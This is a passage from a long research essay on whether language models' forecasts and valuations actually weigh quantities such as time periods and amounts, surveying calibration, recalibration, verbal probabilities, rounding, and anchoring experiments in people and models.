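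Suppose we have a large set of questions about whether a government will fall. Half cover a period of three months and half cover six months. In each half, the governments are an even mix of shaky and secure. Within three months, 30 per cent of the shaky governments and 10 per cent of the secure ones fall, which is 20 per cent overall. Within six months, 60 per cent of the shaky governments and 20 per cent of the secure ones fall, which is 40 per cent overall.

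| | Always says 30% | Goes only by the period | Goes only by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 30% | 20% or 40% | 15% or 45% |
| Average for events that happen | 30.0% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Average for events that don't | 30.0% | 28.6% | 26.8% |
| Discrimination, in points | 0 | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.188 |

All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated, although two of them ignore the period. The one who considers only the state of the government has the best Brier score, because in this example that matters more than the length of the period. That forecaster reports only how strong the case for a fall is, as Kahneman expected people to do when asked about Assad. So neither calibration nor a good Brier score shows that a forecast depends on the period.

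### Calibration within each period

Splitting the questions by length shows that both forecasters who ignore length are miscalibrated within each group. Their forecasts average 30 per cent in both groups, but the answer is yes for 20 per cent of the short questions and 40 per cent of the long ones.

Splitting the questions by period also takes fewer questions than comparing scores. The forecaster who always says 30 per cent has a Brier score only 0.01 worse than the one whose estimates vary with the period, and it takes about 320 questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. The difference between event rates of 20 and 40 per cent reaches twice its standard error after about 80 questions.

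But the short and long questions usually concern different events, so a forecaster who ignores the deadline can still pass. If the long questions are mostly about shaky governments, a forecaster who looks only at the government will give them higher probabilities and may pass. If question writers give slow processes long deadlines, the events in both groups may happen equally often, and then even a forecaster who gives every question the same probability can pass. Only asking the same question with two deadlines, as in Mellers's experiment, rules out both possibilities.

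### As accurate as professionals

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. In each season of its tournament, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

where each p is the probability a team gave to what happened. The bots averaged between −9 and −20 in the four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. A score of −20 means that they gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25, as Wilson reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). By the summer it was −0.26, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Individual professionals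 still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every single bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

On ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their accuracy to current questions. Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts to news. It also cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but the two 2026 seasons have made that evidence out of date. Its point that Metaculus asks only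 short-term questions still holds, and it matters here because a forecaster who ignores the period a question covers loses little accuracy when the periods hardly differ.

It would be hard to get this close to professionals by expressing only an impression of intensity. One difficulty is getting the overall level of the answers right. Assad's regime survived the three months, so by Metaculus's formula the ordinary forecasters' 40 per cent would score −35 against the superforecasters' 15 per cent. A team that often made such errors could not tie with professionals.

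Another difficulty is that 27 of the 99 questions in the spring comparison asked for a quantity, such as the price of petrol or the number of cars Tesla would deliver. To answer these, a forecaster has to spread probability over the possible values, and an impression that deliveries will be "high" isn't enough to decide whether to put most of it near 350,000 or 450,000. The bots did better on these questions than on yes-or-no questions (3.47 against −2.51), although there were too few for a firm comparison.

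Still, the bots could tie while giving the period far too little weight. In the example with governments, the forecaster who always says 30 per cent would lose an average of 2.4 points per question to the one who says 20 or 40. The 95 per cent interval for the bots' spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so a loss of that size could go unnoticed.

Accuracy also doesn't show why a model's forecasts account for the length of the period, if they do. Metaculus runs dozens of bots that differ mainly in the model they use. Their shared prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left before making a forecast, and includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time. The best of these bots came 18th of 173 in the spring, and the instruction to write down the time left may account for part of that result.

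### A wrong scale with a useful ranking

Forecasters can improve a set of raw answers without looking at the questions again. In logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, they use past questions to fit two numbers, a and b, that turn each raw probability p into a corrected one, p′:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model says 45 per cent for every three-month question about governments and 50 per cent for every six-month one, when the true rates are 20 and 40 per cent. Its answers barely differ, but they are in the right order, and recalibrating with a = −0.405 and b = 4.89 corrects their scale to give exactly the true rates. No choice of a and b can do the same for a forecaster who says 30 per cent every time, because the recalibrated answers would still all be equal.

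For Metaculus's bots in the first half of 2025, this correction improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, while knowing the period improved it by 0.01 in the example. A curve like this keeps the answers in the same order as long as b is positive, so the gain came entirely from changing their scale.

The same holds for confidence in factual answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recalibrated GPT-4o's token probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant. The best constant was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 99 per cent for one of two options into 75 per cent. The raw probabilities were therefore far too extreme, but they ranked the answers well. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90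 per cent of the time.

Recalibration gives a model's estimates a scale after they are made, whereas a modulus (a reference case with an assigned value) would have given the jurors a scale before they set their dollar awards. Successful recalibration is therefore no evidence against the view that the estimates express an attitude, since a feeling can also rank cases usefully without having a scale.

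The correction also enlarges every difference between answers, whatever caused it. If an alarming description raises the model's answer from 45 to 50 per cent, the same curve turns that into a rise from 20 to 40 per cent. The correction doesn't change the answers of the forecaster who goes only by the government, because those answers are already calibrated.

### From words to numbers and back

On the attitude account, a model's last step is to translate a judgement such as "unlikely" into a number such as a percentage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* shows that most models can do this fairly reliably. Its 19 models gave numbers to eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain", and on average put them in the same order as people do. Most of the numbers were somewhat higher than people's. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent and people at 37.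 People disagree about that word, and tend to put it either near zero or near 50.

Each model also chose a word for a random number from 0 to 100, then turned the word back into a number in a separate prompt. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. A model that always answered 50 would be off by an average of 25, and four small models did worse than that.

Some of the error is unavoidable because the models used only 8 to 23 different numbers on the way back. If k numbers divide the scale evenly, each covers a range of 100/k points, and the average distance from a point in that range to its middle is a quarter of that, or 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so its average error could not have been less than about 1.7 points.

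Asking for an explanation usually made a model's numbers steadier, but it could also lead the model to estimate the wrong thing. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 per cent because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt's odd wording.

Strong models can evidently convert between words and numbers reasonably well. A simple comparison could help to settle whether they do so when they forecast. If a model's forecasts start out as verbal impressions, they should cluster at the numbers the same model gives for "unlikely", "likely" and so on. They should also be too high for unlikely events, because most models give "unlikely" a higher number than people do.

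### Uncertain in words, certain in numbers

A model can also express its uncertainty in words but not in a number. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, short puzzles about hidden objects. For example, if a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one, is it in the blue one? In 300 such puzzles, the information did not settle the answer.

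The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of these stories when it completed a sentence in words and could write that the pencil "might" be in the blue box. It did so in 27 per cent when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it answered 5 in 80 per cent of the stories.

The prompt may have contributed to the last result. The model gave a confidence score without first answering the question, so it was unclear which answer the score referred to. A 5 could even have meant that the model was certain nobody can tell where the pencil is.

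A second experiment makes it less likely that the model failed to detect the uncertainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activations, that make it more likely to use words like "might". Strengthening these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the verbal version and 30 of 82 in the version with "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 on the numerical scale. On the numerical errors, the model gave the digit 5 an average probability of 95 per cent, which left little room for the features to change the answer.

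This result comes from one small model that answered without written reasoning, and overconfidence tends to be lower in larger models and with written reasoning. The puzzle could easily be adapted to test scope by varying the number of boxes left. With two, five or ten boxes, the chance that the pencil is in the blue one is 50, 20 or 10 per cent, and the scores should fall accordingly.

A model's behaviour can also show how confident it is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had four models answer 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an added option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57 per cent of them and got 69 per cent of the rest right, compared with 64 per cent of the full set. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second, with ten more points of confidence lowering the chance of declining by about 12 points.

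The researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's activations directly. Pushing them towards low confidence made the model decline 66.5 per cent of the questions, and pushing them towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0 per cent. However, the researchers found the direction for confidence by comparing questions that the model strongly preferred to answer rather than decline with questions where this preference was very weak. The push may therefore have acted partly on the preference for declining itself. The first-round prediction doesn't have this weakness.

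The models also stated their confidence in a separate prompt, by choosing one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the recalibrated token probabilities did, and the two correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. But it improved predictions of when each of the four models would decline, so it seems to carry information about what a model will do that the token probabilities lack.

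Finally, the researchers told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, and varied the threshold from 0 to 100 per cent. The model declined more often as the threshold rose, but its scale was off here too. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it should have answered at any threshold below 80, but it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46.

### Rounding the answers

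If a probability is only a rough impression put into a number, its finer digits contain no information, and rounding them away shouldn't make the estimate less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts of world events that 1,832 people made in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Many foreign policy analysts think such forecasts can't support more than a few verbal categories.

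The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into equal ranges and moved every forecast to the middle of its range. With three ranges, for example, anything above 67 per cent becomes 83.3. They then measured how much the Brier score rose on each of 380 questions. The table gives the average rise, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Seven levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
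| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| All | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Grouping untrained forecasters' answers into seven levels kept nearly all the information in them, but superforecasters' answers lost a good deal. In a separate analysis, the average superforecaster could use about eleven levels.

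The large percentage increases in superforecasters' scores come largely from forecasts near 0 and 100. Rounding to two levels turns a forecast of 2 per cent into 25 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.0004 to 0.0625, which is a large percentage increase for superforecasters because their scores were very low to begin with. With seven levels, rounding raised their scores by 86 per cent in the lowest and highest ranges but by only 2 per cent in the middle one, so most of the useful precision was in distinguishing very unlikely events from merely unlikely ones.

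Rounding to the middle of a range also shifts the level of the answers, which can look like a loss of information. In the example with governments, rounding to two levels would turn a constant forecast of 30 per cent into 25 and raise its Brier score slightly, although a constant forecast has no information to lose. Replacing each forecast with the average forecast in its range avoids this. The constant forecast then stays at 30, while the forecasts of 20 and 40 per cent both become 30, which raises their score from 0.200 to 0.210. Friedman and colleagues also tried a version of this method, and their findings held.

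A search found no studies that apply the test to language models' forecasts, though one may exist. The test would need some adjustment, because models often write only a few different numbers. On the set of sentences for which Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidences, rounding to eight levels would lose nothing. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick also cluster on round numbers when they rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and that the pattern changes on a coarser scale or one that starts at 20 or 40.

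Asking for more digits may not help. The models in *Dutch Books for Language Models* had to give four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can account for only about a fortieth of GPT-OSS-120B's average inconsistency. But this calculation assumes that the model uses all four decimals. If it rounds to the nearest five percentage points and writes 0.4000, that rounding could account for much more.

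A better test would round a weighted average over every possible digit, or the average of many runs. If rounding lowers accuracy, the finer differences contained information that a single written answer hides. That information could still be a finely graded impression, so the test is more informative about scope when the same question is asked with two deadlines. Researchers would replace the two answers with their average and check whether accuracy fell. If it did not, the model's response to the deadline had added nothing useful.

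## How far an irrelevant number moves the answer

Tests of scope change something that ought to affect the answer, but researchers can also put an irrelevant number in front of the question. If that number pulls the answer towards itself, it is called an anchor. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment in 1974. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65.

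Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed an anchoring index, which divides the difference between the median answers by the difference between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median after high anchor} - \text{median after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} \approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. Across 20 questions about quantities such as the length of the Amazon, Jacowitz and Kahneman found a median index of 0.49.

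Participants might suspect that an experimenter picked the number for a reason. Timothy Wilson and colleagues ruled this out by having people write down the last four digits of their own social security number. The participants then said whether the local yellow pages listed more or fewer doctors than that number, and estimated how many it listed. Their estimates correlated strongly with the digits they had written down.

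### Anchored dollars and anchored feet

Kahneman and colleagues use anchoring to argue that dollar answers lack a fixed unit. If a stray number in the question can shift the level people start from when they have no modulus, their concern for the birds can't have fixed that level very firmly. Without the evidence from anchoring, the starting level could still mean something, for instance if people who care more start higher.

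In a study by Donald Green, Jacowitz, Kahneman and Daniel McFadden, visitors to a science museum said what they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. Those who first considered $5 offered an average of $20.30, and those who first considered $400 offered $143.12. An anchor 80 times as high therefore multiplied the average offer by about seven, whereas in the oil-pond survey, a hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by a tenth.

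However, the same visitors also estimated the height of the tallest redwood in California. Their average estimate was 282 feet after an anchor of 180 feet and 844 feet after an anchor of 1,200. Calculated from averages instead of medians, the index is 0.55 for the redwood and 0.31 for the birds. Feet are a fixed unit and the tree has a true height, yet the anchor moved people's estimates of it more than their answers about the birds. Strong anchoring therefore shows that people are unsure what level to answer at, but not that the scale has no unit.

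Anchoring also affects yes-or-no answers. Across the five questions in the museum study, only 4.3 per cent of people who saw no anchor gave an answer above the highest anchor. When others had to say whether that anchor was too high or too low, 21.6 per cent said it was too low. For the two payment questions, the average that researchers would infer from yes-or-no answers was about four times the average of the amounts people named themselves. Every water-quality vote showed the model a tax, which may have acted as an anchor. This could partly explain why two models recommended a $3,000 tax although they had named much lower maximums when asked directly.

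### Old models and new questions

The wheel-of-fortune experiment may appear many times in a language model's training data, so repeating the original question could test the model's memory. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, kept the original only as a check and wrote five new questions, such as what percentage of UN members are Asian or French-speaking countries. One set used the original anchors of 10 and 65, and another used pairs from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90, also 55 points apart.

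For the six open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%" instead of having the models write answers, then scaled these probabilities to sum to one and used them to compute an average answer. This can reveal a shift too small to change the most likely answer. With the original anchors, the typical shift between the low and high anchors was 7.17 points, an index of 0.13. Most shifts were positive with the new pairs too, though Llama-2-7B's were sometimes negative.

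The average can shift simply because a model repeats the anchor. Suppose a model gives 13 per cent of its probability to the anchor and divides the rest in the same way whatever the anchor is. The average then moves by 0.13 × 55, or about 7 points, even though the model's estimate hasn't changed. Most of these models learned only to continue text, so they could easily behave this way. If they did, the full distribution would show a spike at the anchor, whereas a real change in the estimate would also raise the probability of nearby numbers.

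Current models vary widely. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13 per cent for GPT-4o in a pricing task and 6 per cent for GPT-4.5. The other models in the comparison gave the same price whatever the anchor, so their index was zero, but a model with one stock answer for a type of product would also score zero. Neither a zero index nor a high one is evidence of whether a model weighs amounts.

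### Tracing the anchor through a model

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry the anchor's influence. They turned 100 questions from human anchoring studies into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, including the right answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine preceded each question and contained one of the two anchors or, as a control, a string of Xs of matching length.

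The four models tested were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without training to follow instructions. On average, all four models' answers moved towards the anchor. Because the options run from the low anchor to the high one, adding the shifts towards the two anchors gives a rough anchoring index. It is 0.34 for the instruction-trained Qwen and about 0.08 for both versions of Llama.

To find the pathways, Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between a model's components by how much they seemed to affect the model's choice between the right option and the anchor's option. They then ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections as they were, and gave everything else the values it had in the anchored run. If the kept connections are responsible for the anchor's effect, the model should behave as if it had seen no anchor.

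Low and high anchors used mostly the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5 per cent of connections were the same for both, and a ranking made with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Training to follow instructions changed the pathways more than switching between low and high anchors did. In the base Qwen model with low anchors, the top 5 per cent of connections by its own ranking recovered 92 per cent of the difference between the control and anchored runs, but the top 5 per cent by the instruction-trained version's ranking recovered only 29 per cent.

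These pathways may partly match a number in the story to the same number in the list of options. A model that treated the slot machine's number as a useful clue might also use the same pathways for low and high anchors. Because the model has to pick from a fixed list, the experiment can't show whether the anchor changes the model's scale or replaces its estimate. The instruction-trained Qwen shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66 per cent of the questions when it had nine options, but on only 2 per cent when it had two. With two options, a high anchor also lowered its average answer.

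### Why an uncertain estimator should move

According to Owusu and colleagues' summary of an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate. Susceptibility therefore depends more on a model's confidence in its answer than on whether the answer is right.

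This is also how a sensible estimator would treat a hint. Suppose it has its own estimate, with an uncertainty (variance) of σ² on a logarithmic scale, and considers the hint to have an uncertainty of τ². Under standard assumptions, the best answer is a weighted average:

$$\ln(\text{answer}) = (1-w)\,\ln(\text{own estimate}) + w\,\ln(\text{hint}), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

The less certain the estimator's own estimate is, the larger w is and the further the answer moves. The formula leaves out accuracy because an estimator can't measure its own error. If its own estimate and the hint are equally uncertain, w is 0.5, which is close to the median index of 0.49 in people, though that index isn't logarithmic.

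An estimator that is swayed by an irrelevant number could still be fully sensitive to scope. It might correctly estimate that 200 ponds need a hundred times as many nets as two ponds, but its estimate for one pond might be uncertain, so that any possible clue shifts it. Anchoring alone is therefore no evidence that a number expresses an attitude.

A random number carries no information about the answer, so an estimator should ignore it. Wilson's participants were influenced by one anyway. Models may be influenced for a different reason, since in most of the text they learn from, a number just before a question is related to the answer. Researchers can test whether a model uses an anchor as a hint by keeping the number the same and changing its stated source.

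### Does reasoning protect against anchors?

If anchoring is a hasty response, as many psychologists believe, a model that reasons at length before answering should resist it better. The evidence conflicts. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over 161 second-hand goods, with the seller sometimes told to open with a high price. They measured how much worse the deal became for the buyer, relative to the gap between the buyer's target price and the highest price it should accept.

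| Buyer | Loss when the seller opens high | Loss when the buyer is also warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. That holds for QwQ, but o1 did no better than GPT-4o unless the prompt mentioned the seller's tactic.

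A seller's opening price is also a poor example of an irrelevant number, since it helps the buyer judge what the seller might accept. Telling the seller to open high may have changed more than its first offer. In one example with GPT-4o on both sides, the seller of an apartment opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When told to open high, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, an index of 1.5. A buyer who only moves towards the anchor can't produce an index above 1, so the seller probably also conceded less.

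In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models business scenarios from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), in which the model estimates a percentage on an 11-point scale. In the anchored version, the model first compares the quantity with a given number. This anchor shifted the answers of all seven models in the expected direction, by an average of 16 per cent of the scale. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it by about a tenth, but with only five scenarios this could be chance (p = 0.057).

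The amount of reasoning varied less than Kraishan intended. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens at every setting above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at its highest setting, far below its limit of 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model reasoned more, but their reasoning could not be switched off. The study is fair evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning make little difference, but it cannot show the effect of long reasoning.

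The two results may be compatible if reasoning helps only when it leads to a firmer estimate. A model haggling as a buyer has a target price, and reasoning can bring it back to that price. With an invented company's figures, the model has nothing to recall, so its estimate may be no firmer after reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a study could measure confidence before and after reasoning and check whether anchoring falls only where confidence rises.

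### Asking for five estimates

People's guesses often improve when they make several and average them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a version of this on models. Jhang asked for a single number in one prompt and for five estimates with weights adding up to one in another, then took the weighted average of the five. When asked for a single number, one model gave a statement a probability of 2 per cent. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.925 per cent.

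The anchoring test used 50 questions of fact. The high anchor was one and a half times the right answer, and the low anchor was the right answer divided by one and a half. The prompt attributed the number either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. Jhang measured the index on a logarithmic scale, so that it corresponds to w in the formula for hints:

$$\text{log index} = \frac{\ln(\text{answer after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{answer after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

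When asked for one number after seeing a random anchor, Qwen3-8B almost copied the anchor, with an anchoring index of 0.946. Asking for five estimates instead lowered its index to 0.338 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.039 to 0.197. The anchors hardly moved the single-number answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The drop in Qwen's index suggests that the model drew on more than the anchor. If it had only scattered five estimates around the anchor in the same proportions each time, their average would have followed the anchor as closely as the single answer did. But the figures for Qwen and GPT-OSS-120B are only descriptive, because Jhang's main statistical tests did not cover these comparisons.

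The models also differed in how they responded to the two sources. The contrast between the sources is least informative for the strongest models because they often knew the answer, and as Jhang points out, a model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore both sources. A better test of whether models take hints would use quantities that no model can know exactly.

When a model gives several estimates, changes in its answers may come from the request rather than the averaging. In a later experiment on probability problems, asking for weights as well as estimates altered the estimates themselves and increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to average the same five estimates, instead of counting them equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 percentage points. The five estimates are also not independent guesses, because they come from a single response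 and each can depend on the ones before it.

### Crossing the anchor with the amount

A sharper experiment varies the anchor and the scope together. Suppose a model says, in separate prompts, what a household should pay to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds. Some prompts contain no anchor, some mention $10 and some mention $160. If A is the anchor, q the number of birds and ε the scope elasticity without an anchor, there are two simple ways for the anchor to act:

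$$\text{as a modulus:}\quad \ln(\text{answer}) = \ln m(A) + \varepsilon \ln q$$

$$\text{as a replacement:}\quad \ln(\text{answer}) = (1-w)(c + \varepsilon \ln q) + w \ln A$$

In the first formula, the anchor sets the starting level m, which multiplies every answer and leaves the elasticity at ε. In the second, c is a constant and the anchor takes over a share w of the answer, so the elasticity falls to (1 − w)ε. If w is 1, the model just copies the anchor. Invented figures show the difference:

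| | 2,000 birds | 200,000 birds | Ratio | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | $20 | $80 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Modulus, anchor of $10 | $10 | $40 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Modulus, anchor of $160 | $40 | $160 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Half replaced, anchor of $10 | $14 | $28 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Half replaced, anchor of $160 | $57 | $113 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Copied, anchor of $10 | $10 | $10 | 1 | 0 |
| Copied, anchor of $160 | $160 | $160 | 1 | 0 |

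The modulus and the half replacement both have a log index of 0.5 at either number of birds, so an ordinary anchoring study could not distinguish between them, but comparing the ratios can.

Researchers need prompts without an anchor as well as prompts with low and high ones. When the anchor replaces half of the estimate, the ratio is 2 after either anchor, so comparing only those two conditions would wrongly suggest that anchoring leaves the response to scope intact. Researchers also have to compare ratios rather than differences in dollars. Under the modulus account, the extra birds add $30 after the low anchor and $120 after the high one, which could be mistaken for a change in the model's sensitivity to the number of birds.

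The anchors must stay the same for every amount. Jhang's anchors rise in proportion to the right answer, which suits a comparison of sources, but a model that copied them would appear perfectly sensitive to scope. The answers also need an unbounded scale, because a ceiling alone would shrink the ratio between answers for large and small amounts after a high anchor. Finally, the model must respond to scope without an anchor. If it offers $40 for any number of birds, it has no sensitivity to scope for an anchor to preserve or reduce.

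Averages can also hide differences between individual runs. A model that copies the anchor in half of its runs and ignores it in the others would give average answers of $15 and $45 after the low anchor, and $90 and $120 after the high one. The ratios would be 3 and 1.3, which could look like partial replacement, but half of the individual answers would match the anchor exactly, at $10 or $160.

If the ratios survive, the model's answers respond to the amount, but their overall level is not firmly set. They could still be useful for comparing programmes, though not for deciding what any one of them is worth. In that case, anchoring would support the view of Kahneman and colleagues that dollar answers lack a unit, but not their further claim that the answers neglect the amount.

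A smaller ratio is harder to interpret, because the same formula describes both a sensible response to a hint and replacement of the estimate by the number. Varying the source of the number can distinguish them. If the prompt attributes the $160 to economists who studied the birds, even a good estimator should give it some weight. If the $160 comes from a slot machine, w should be zero and the ratio should stay at 4. If the ratio shrank equally in both cases, that would mean the number displaces the estimate whether or not it is informative.

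Researchers could also make the anchor a real modulus by attaching it to a definite amount, for example by telling the model that a panel of experts valued saving 20,000 birds at $40 per household. A model that tracks the amount should then give less than $40 for 2,000 birds and more than $40 for 200,000, while one that repeats the anchor would give $40 for both.

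## Telling real weighing from a learned rule

If a model is told that experts valued saving 20,000 birds at $40, it can answer $4 for 2,000 birds and $400 for 200,000 by simple proportion, without considering anything about birds. A model that weighs an amount gives it more or less influence as the circumstances justify. A model following a learned rule, such as "multiply by the number of birds" or "recommend 1 per cent of the household's income", applies it whether or not it suits the case.

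People follow rules too, but few of the shoppers and museum visitors in the original experiments can have read about such tests beforehand. Language models probably have read about them. A model that fails a scope test could be copying the flat answers that people gave, and one that passes could be applying the economists' prediction. *Validity Without Ground Truth* acknowledges this risk. Alexander and Kling left out the published name of the water-quality scale to make the original survey harder to recall, but they say this only limits the problem.

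### Answers a model may have read

Reading about a bias can make a model show it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They showed GPT-4o a paper's abstract, then had it accept or reject coin tosses that could win it $6 or lose it up to $10. After an abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, the model's choices implied a weight of 1.79. The implied weight was 1.04 after an abstract that reported 1.07, and 1.09 without an abstract. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-72B (1.17 against 1.05).

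Some of this copying may be obedience, because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result that obedience can't explain. Twelve models read a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about mistakes in risky choices and were told to avoid those mistakes. On three questions, they gave rational answers 29 percentage points less often than when the prompt only told them to act as rational investors. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. But the answers typical of people also became about 20 points more common, though this estimate is less certain, and that increase suggests copying.

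Both studies put the research in the prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) instead tested what models had learned in training. It ran classic experiments on them, with or without naming the experiment, using either the textbook material or invented material. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people hear others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and go along with it about a third of the time. GPT-OSS-120B never did so when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed in 83 per cent of trials, sometimes after stating the right answer. With strings of symbols instead of lines, it conformed in 39 per cent.

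Another result in the same study shows that new material isn't a complete safeguard. People tend to prefer a gamble when a choice is described in terms of losses, and a sure outcome when it is described in terms of gains. GPT-OSS-120B showed this framing effect only when the prompt named it, but the effect was larger with an invented scenario (0.79) than with the textbook one (0.62). A model that merely recalled the published figures would show a larger effect with the textbook scenario. But as Bose points out, GPT-OSS-120B could still have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and applied that to new content. The comparison used only one scenario of each kind.

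*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry less about memorisation. Ten models took part in 12 classic studies and mostly recognised them, but still reproduced the human results poorly. Rewording or anonymising the material changed their scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that memorisation does not threaten their findings. That is reasonable for a benchmark that checks whether many simulated participants produce the same effects as people. But a flat response to scope is much easier to copy than those effects, because the model only has to name a typical sum whatever the quantity in the question. Few studies would catch this, since few use new material. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios.

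One drawback of invented material is that the model has nothing to go on except the prompt. In Bose's anchoring test, the anchor had no effect on GPT-OSS-120B's answers to general knowledge questions (an index of 0), but the model's estimates for quantities of invented commodities nearly matched it (about 0.95). A new scenario for a scope test should therefore combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way, so that the model can also draw on what it knows.

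### A coin game with infinite value

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite, because every possible toss adds a dollar to it:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n} \times 2^n = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

People nevertheless offer only small sums to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At the higher of two randomness settings, 26 models gave a finite amount, and the median was $10, a small sum like those people offer.

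The researchers then stopped the game after 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars if none came up heads. Each toss still adds a dollar to the average prize, and the final prize adds one more, so the average is $21. Most models bid exactly that. Huang and colleagues classed 26 of the 28 models as "computationally rational", a label that also covers infinite or impossible bids.

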